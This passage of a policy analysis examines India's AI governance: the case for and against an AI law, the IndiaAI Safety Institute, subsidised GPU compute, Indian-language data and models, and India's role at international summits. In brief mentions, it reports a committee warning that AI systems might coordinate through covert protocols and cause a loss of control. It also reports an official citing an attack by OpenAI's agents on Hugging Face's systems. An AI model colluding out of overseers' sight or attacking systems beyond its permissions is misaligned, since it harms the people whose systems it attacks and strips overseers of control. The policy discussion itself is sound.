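Existing law also depends on people knowing they have been wronged. One of Mohanty and Sahu's experts described a case in which a hospital collects a patient's health data for a diagnosis, and the data is then used to train an AI model without the patient's knowledge. India's data protection law covers the use of personal data without consent, but patients can't complain about a use they don't know about. The expert concluded that consent-based rules "break down completely" for AI. A duty to disclose would help, but it would have to bind companies that would prefer not to disclose.

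The argument is stronger still for the state's own use of AI, because people cannot switch to a competitor if, for example, police facial recognition wrongly identifies them. The drafting committee admitted that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate the AI they buy or to oversee its use, and recommended training. It gave practical guidance for industry and regulators, but none specifically for public bodies that use AI on citizens. Its survey of foreign rules includes New Zealand's 2020 Algorithm Charter, which contains six commitments on how government uses algorithms. India could adopt a similar charter without passing a law, though it would give citizens less to rely on in court than a law would.

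Another argument for a law became hard to dismiss in 2026, when India regulated AI by imposing a three-hour takedown duty through rules that ministers can change without a new Act. If ministers are going to regulate anyway, a statute could specify who may order a removal, on what grounds, and how to appeal. People who fear heavy-handed government therefore have as much reason to want such a law as people who fear AI companies.

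### The case for waiting

The best reply is that "AI" is a poor subject for a statute. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that commented on the January draft, pointed out that machine learning applications had existed for thirty years and that many concerns attributed to AI are not unique to it. A fraud victim, for example, loses the same money whether the criminal used a video model or a talented mimic, and a law covering only the first case would mostly create legal disputes. On this view, India should amend its laws on fraud, discrimination and data so that they apply whatever tool the wrongdoer used. Courts can do some of this work, and IAPP noted in April 2026 that Indian courts were doing more about AI-related harms.

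One industry executive told Mohanty and Sahu that "urgency will create problematic regulation". Academics worried that new rules could cut off their access to AI systems for research on disasters and cybersecurity. The government's copyright committee is also months late with a working paper, so the government may struggle to write a good law on the rest of AI.

Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India has made the more positive case that India has most to gain from using AI widely. In The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025), he contrasted this with the preoccupation with superintelligence in the United States and China. Bhattacharjee was more guarded in *India's New AI Guidelines*. He thought India's participatory approach could suit developing economies, but that its flexibility might also be a weakness and that much would depend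 on implementation.

These arguments are strong against a single statute for every use of AI, but much weaker against a duty to tell job applicants that software ranked them, which costs little and is unlikely to go out of date. They hardly apply to the state's own use of AI. Rules for police procurement would burden a startup in Bengaluru only if it wanted to sell to the police, and in that case it might welcome knowing the standard.

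The government could help settle the disagreement over voluntary commitments by publishing how many companies have made them, what they tested and what they fixed. The drafting committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. With a few years of such records, India would know much more about whether self-regulation works and which harms escape existing law. Without them, the need for more evidence can justify delaying a law indefinitely.

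### Whether stronger models change the answer

Mohanty and Sahu thought the risk of superintelligence called for no new regulation. The drafting committee gave advanced AI more attention, warning that AI systems might coordinate through covert protocols and cause a "disruptive loss of control". It recommended audit trails, human oversight at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers where humans are too slow. But its recommendations were not binding, and the committee still told regulators to prioritize "real and present harm".

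Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models and avoid frontier systems from foreign companies. This would reduce India's dependence on a few suppliers, which Mohanty and Sahu had listed as a systemic risk. But it would not protect anyone from an attacker who uses a foreign model, and a weaker Indian model might be worse at defending the network it runs on.

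Both supporters and opponents of a law can cite the delayed consultation paper. If developments in AI can make a consultation paper outdated before it is published, they could do the same to a statute, and Parliament is slower to amend a statute than a ministry is to rewrite a paper. But if a ministry postpones its proposals whenever AI advances, it will never publish them.

A short law could deal with much of this. Parliament could require developers to test their most capable models and report serious incidents, and let a regulator update the technical thresholds as models improve. Mohanty and Sahu proposed similar reserve powers in the fifth step of their roadmap, but the drafting committee left them out in 2025. If India had adopted them then, with an independent body to judge the evidence, MeitY could have responded to the new models without first writing a law.

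## A safety institute, computing power and India's role abroad

Judging the evidence about a new AI model requires people who know how to test one. Interviewees had described five weaknesses in the Indian state to Mohanty and Sahu, including a lack of technical expertise. The safety institute Mohanty and Sahu proposed would supply "independent expertise" through basic research, safety testing, training, and cooperation with similar bodies abroad. It would also help officials classify risks and look for gaps in existing law.

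Such an institute might also lead to better official guidance, since officials who understand a system can write more clearly about it. But it would do little for an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. She needs an authority that can inspect the company's records and order it to compensate her. The case for relying on existing law therefore depends at least as much on who enforces it. The authors left open whether that should be a stronger MeitY or a new regulator.

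They also didn't explain what "independent" meant. An institute can be independent of the companies whose models it tests, or of the ministry that wants those companies to succeed. Independence from the ministry is harder to arrange in India, because MeitY runs the IndiaAI Mission. The paper includes a warning from experts that the government should think carefully about the institute's scope and structure, but no design. Two earlier Carnegie India essays, one co-written by Mohanty, had gone into more detail.

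### Testing models or building them

In a June 2024 essay, Mohanty and Bharadwaj described the origins of AI safety institutes. Companies used to brief officials on the risks of their most advanced models, but at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 they agreed to independent testing. Britain set up an institute that had tested five models by the time of the essay. The United States placed its institute inside a standards agency, and Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre. The EU's AI Office could use legal powers under the AI Act, while the British institute had no regulatory powers.

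They gave several reasons for an Indian safety institute. The IndiaAI Mission already had a pillar for safe and trusted AI, and an institute could give its projects expertise and institutional backing. It would also keep India in the international talks. They thought companies would probably support it because national testing capacity "could help counteract burdensome regulation". That argument may be good politics, but relying on it is risky, because companies that back an institute in the hope of avoiding rules will be unhappy when it finds a reason for a new rule.

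Chaudhuri wanted something quite different. In September 2024 he reported that people in India were split over a safety institute. Some thought it could bring technical skills that the government lacked and give developing countries a say in global norms. Others feared it would become one more bureaucracy, or suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. He proposed a hub at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, which need not be called an institute. Technologists from Kenya, Nauru or Germany could come to work on agriculture, water or health, using cheap compute and open-source language models adapted to local data. Regulation would stay with the ministries.

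The two designs differ on testing. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had in mind a body that evaluates models and advises the government on their risks. Chaudhuri said his hub would meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley, but nearly everything he described was about building useful applications. Such a hub might help farmers a great deal, but India would still have to ask another government whether a new model could help someone attack the power grid.

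Part of the resistance also came from a mistaken view of the foreign institutes. According to Chaudhuri, sceptics saw them as essentially rule-making bodies, which was true of the EU's office but not of the British one. India could have set up a testing institute without creating another regulator.

Sahiba (2024), who worked at The Dialogue, a Delhi think tank, took a middle position that October in *India's AI Safety Institute*. Sahiba wanted a well-funded body with leading researchers that would test systems, set standards and advise. A central hub would coordinate companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies, and the work would focus on how sectors such as healthcare and finance use AI.

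A month later, Mohanty and Sahu kept the proposal for testing and added that India should design its institute "from the ground up" for its own needs. That phrase is close to Chaudhuri's thinking, and they thanked him for commenting on a draft.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and how the government would select its members. MeitY's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answers neither question. It mentions India's share of projects on the software platform GitHub and a Stanford ranking, and describes each pillar of the IndiaAI Mission. It does say that the government had held a consultation on the institute's framework, scope and operating model.

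The announcement came on 30 January 2025, ten weeks after Mohanty and Sahu's paper. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the Mission would incubate the institute on a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. In May IndiaAI invited partners to apply. Each would set up a "cell" and do the work the hub assigned.

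Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, dated the institute's launch to March 2024. That can't be right, because the government was still telling Parliament about a consultation nine months later. The date probably comes from the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 and which IndiaAI's page on the institute mentions first.

The Mission had chosen its first eight safety projects before it announced the institute, since the December reply to Parliament lists the same ones. In one, the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, which means removing particular material from what a trained model has learned without damaging the rest. Another group is developing a three-step process for certifying that an AI system is fair in Indian conditions. Civic Data Labs is building a toolkit that lets citizens take part in auditing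 algorithms. A second round drew more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, and the winners included a project on gender bias in agricultural AI. By late 2025 there were thirteen projects in all.

Much of this is research that foreign institutes are unlikely to do for India. A tool that finds bias in an Indian hospital's diagnostic system could prevent harm, and the people able to build it mostly work in universities, so it makes sense to fund their work there. But none of the first eight projects, as MeitY describes them, involves testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The closest is a project at Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, on gaps in existing frameworks for testing large language models.

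It is also unclear how far the institute exists. In March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already at work. But seven months later, more than twenty months after the institute was announced, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said the Mission would add to its thirteen projects after the institute's "formal constitution", as Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported. The previous week, Hindustan Times had run an opinion article headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). India seems to have a funded set of safety projects under the institute's name, but has yet to set up the body that should direct them.

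The institute is much less independent than Mohanty and Sahu asked for. It is part of a Mission whose main purpose is to expand Indian AI, under the ministry that makes AI policy. Its partners depend on the hub for their tasks. Companies may also become partners, which brings in useful knowledge but could let a firm help write guidance for its own products. Neither MeitY's announcement nor IndiaAI's call for partners names a director, gives staff numbers or sets a separate budget.

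The institute's mandate covers research, Indian benchmarks and frameworks, training, and preparing for "next-generation AI systems". It doesn't include the power to demand access to a company's model. Mohanty and Sahu hadn't asked for that power, and the British institute had no regulatory powers when it tested models. But companies that had made commitments at Bletchley cooperated with the British testers. Without legal powers, the Indian institute would need similar commitments, and staff able to make use of them.

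Its testing capacity looks thin. At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Developing Indian ones is among the first tasks in the institute's mandate. Vatsa's claim is sweeping and may overlook some academic work, but his university has one of the Mission's first safety projects, so he is probably familiar with the programme.

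Money may be part of the problem. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the whole Mission spent Rs 19.24 crore in the 2024–25 financial year. The government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for the next year, then cut the estimate to Rs 800 crore, and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the Mission spends the full Rs 1,800 crore over those two years, it will have used about 18 percent of its Rs 10,372 crore budget after three of its five years.

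### 38,000 GPUs and no published estimate of need

Researchers also need chips to test models on, and India has moved much faster here. In their February 2024 essay, Mohanty and Sahu advised the government to first reliably measure how much compute the country had and would need. Officials could then decide, for example, which kinds of chip to subsidise and manufacture at home. The long-term aim was a self-sufficient supply that could grow and last. Mohanty and Sahu expected high prices, a shortage of skilled workers and a concentrated market to make this difficult.

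The cabinet approved the Mission two weeks later, with its target of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs). That was too little time to do the measuring, and officials may well have chosen the number before the essay appeared.

By January 2025 the total was more than 18,000 chips. MeitY had invited companies to rent them out through the Mission, and of the nineteen that bid, ten had passed the technical review. The total therefore reflects what suppliers could offer, and the ministry's announcement gives no estimate of what Indian researchers and startups needed. In March 2026 *India's AI Push*, from ISPP, a public policy school in Delhi, put the number at more than 38,000, available at Rs 65 an hour. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reported that there were fourteen providers and that the government was adding another 20,000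 chips. In October Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, described proposals for 10,000 more and a government guarantee of GPU usage for up to five years.

India has nearly four times as many GPUs as it first aimed for, which is an achievement, but the number of chips is a poor measure of compute because the chips vary widely in power. The 2025 price list ranges from Nvidia's modest L4, at Rs 50 an hour on demand, to the far more powerful H100 SXM, at Rs 170, and includes Amazon chips that are not GPUs. The Rs 65 figure is presumably an average across these chips after the subsidy, under which the Mission pays up to 40 percent of an eligible user's costs.

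The advertised discounts also call for some caution. MeitY gave the market price of one H100 SXM as Rs 480 an hour, but that of a module of eight as Rs 11,208, almost three times as much per chip. The winning bid was Rs 170 per chip in both cases, so the ministry could report a discount of 65 percent on one chip and 88 percent on eight.

The budget also suggests that the government doesn't expect the available chips to be fully used. If users pay Rs 65 per GPU-hour after a 40 percent subsidy, the state pays about Rs 43, and running 38,000 GPUs around the clock for a year would cost it roughly Rs 1,440 crore. The entire Mission has Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. This calculation is rough, since the subsidy varies and no data centre is completely full, but the gap is large.

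None of these figures is the measurement of demand that Mohanty and Sahu recommended, and the government does not appear to have published one. A survey in 2024 may have been of limited use, because demand depends on price and nobody in India had been able to rent an H100 so cheaply. But the Mission now rents compute through its own portal and should know who books which chips and for how long. Measuring demand matters more now than it did in 2024 because a five-year guarantee is under discussion, and the state would presumably bear the cost if demand fell short or better chips made these ones obsolete.

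Self-sufficiency is further off, since all the chips on the 2025 list come from the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon. Aryan reported that India was looking into developing its own GPUs, particularly for inference (running a finished model), which is less demanding than training a new one.

### Data and models in Indian languages

The February essay also gave advice on data. Mohanty and Sahu thought the most urgent problem was the lack of structured material in Indian languages, which led to bias and left many people out. They wanted India to make more digital content accessible and share data with other countries, so that the main models would represent Indian culture. They also noted that India's data protection law excludes publicly available personal data, which might allow companies to train models on it. That would help developers, but people who have posted details such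 as their phone numbers on public pages may object.

The government has since built AIKosh, a shared platform that held 7,541 datasets and 273 models by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. Users had downloaded items 26,000 times by the end of 2025, about three times per item, so much of the collection probably gets little use. In October 2026 MeitY added a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026).

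In the essay, Mohanty and Sahu described a debate over whether India could meet its goals with small open-source models built for particular tasks or needed large proprietary ones, which were mostly foreign. They agreed with the prevailing view that there was room for both. Some technologists preferred closed systems for military use. Mohanty and Sahu pointed out that India's policy since 2014 had been to encourage open-source software in government, and that the country would have to decide whether this applied to AI.

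The government chose to fund twelve teams, selected from more than 500 proposals, to build Indian models. Several launched models in February 2026, and another model, Chariot-1, followed on 26 November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, noted that the most advanced reasoning models still came from American and Chinese laboratories and that India was concentrating on spreading everyday uses of AI. Construction World reported that some Indian models beat leading foreign ones on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. If Vatsa is right, however, India has no test of its own for whether a model is safe.

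### Speaking for the Global South

Mohanty and Sahu had some reason to expect India's light-touch approach to appeal to developing countries wary of a focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or its future. At a 2023 meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an alliance of countries that India then chaired, members agreed to promote fair access to AI resources for developing countries. People involved in the negotiations told Chaudhuri that access to computing power was at least as important as safety.

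India had its best chance to make the case in February 2026, when it hosted the fourth of the summits that began at Bletchley. It named the meeting the AI Impact Summit, where Britain had used the name AI Safety Summit. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes. A few months beforehand, Ray noticed that the IndiaAI Safety Institute was missing from the agenda. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, wrote that India had emphasised public services, farming, healthcare and education, while the debate in some advanced economies centred on frontier models and strategic competition. The summit cost Rs 65 crore, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. That is more than three times what the IndiaAI Mission spent in 2024–25.

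The summit shows that India promoted its message abroad much as the essay had anticipated. It is weaker evidence that other countries wanted light regulation. A government can want cheap chips and better data in its own languages and still want strict rules for companies. Brazil, for instance, was considering a binding, risk-based AI law when Mohanty and Sahu surveyed other countries in November 2024. India's offer of access probably has more appeal than its regulatory style, and the essay does not separate the two. In July 2026 India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a United Nations meeting that developing countries had to close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

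Indian officials have also grown more worried about advanced models. Shrivastava, an Indian official who runs a programme to promote AI, said the world badly needed regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither is an existential threat, but both are problems at the frontier of AI, and Shrivastava now treats them as India's concern.

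India has had a smaller part in the technical work. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten rich countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of safety institutes. India was not among them, although it joined a broader ministerial statement supporting cooperation on safety. Mohanty and Sahu wanted the Indian institute to work with this network. Until the government formally sets up the institute, India can contribute little to the network beyond the results of separate projects.

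The same weakness affects its diplomacy. After the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava objected that the two leading powers should not set safety rules alone. He has a good case, because poorer countries have safety problems that neither power has much reason to study. Ray gives the example of a system that advises small farmers and is accurate on average but fails in extreme weather, when a family could lose its crop by relying on a confident wrong forecast. An Indian institute that tested for failures like this and published the results would give Kenya or Nepal a practical reason to want India involved in setting safety rules.
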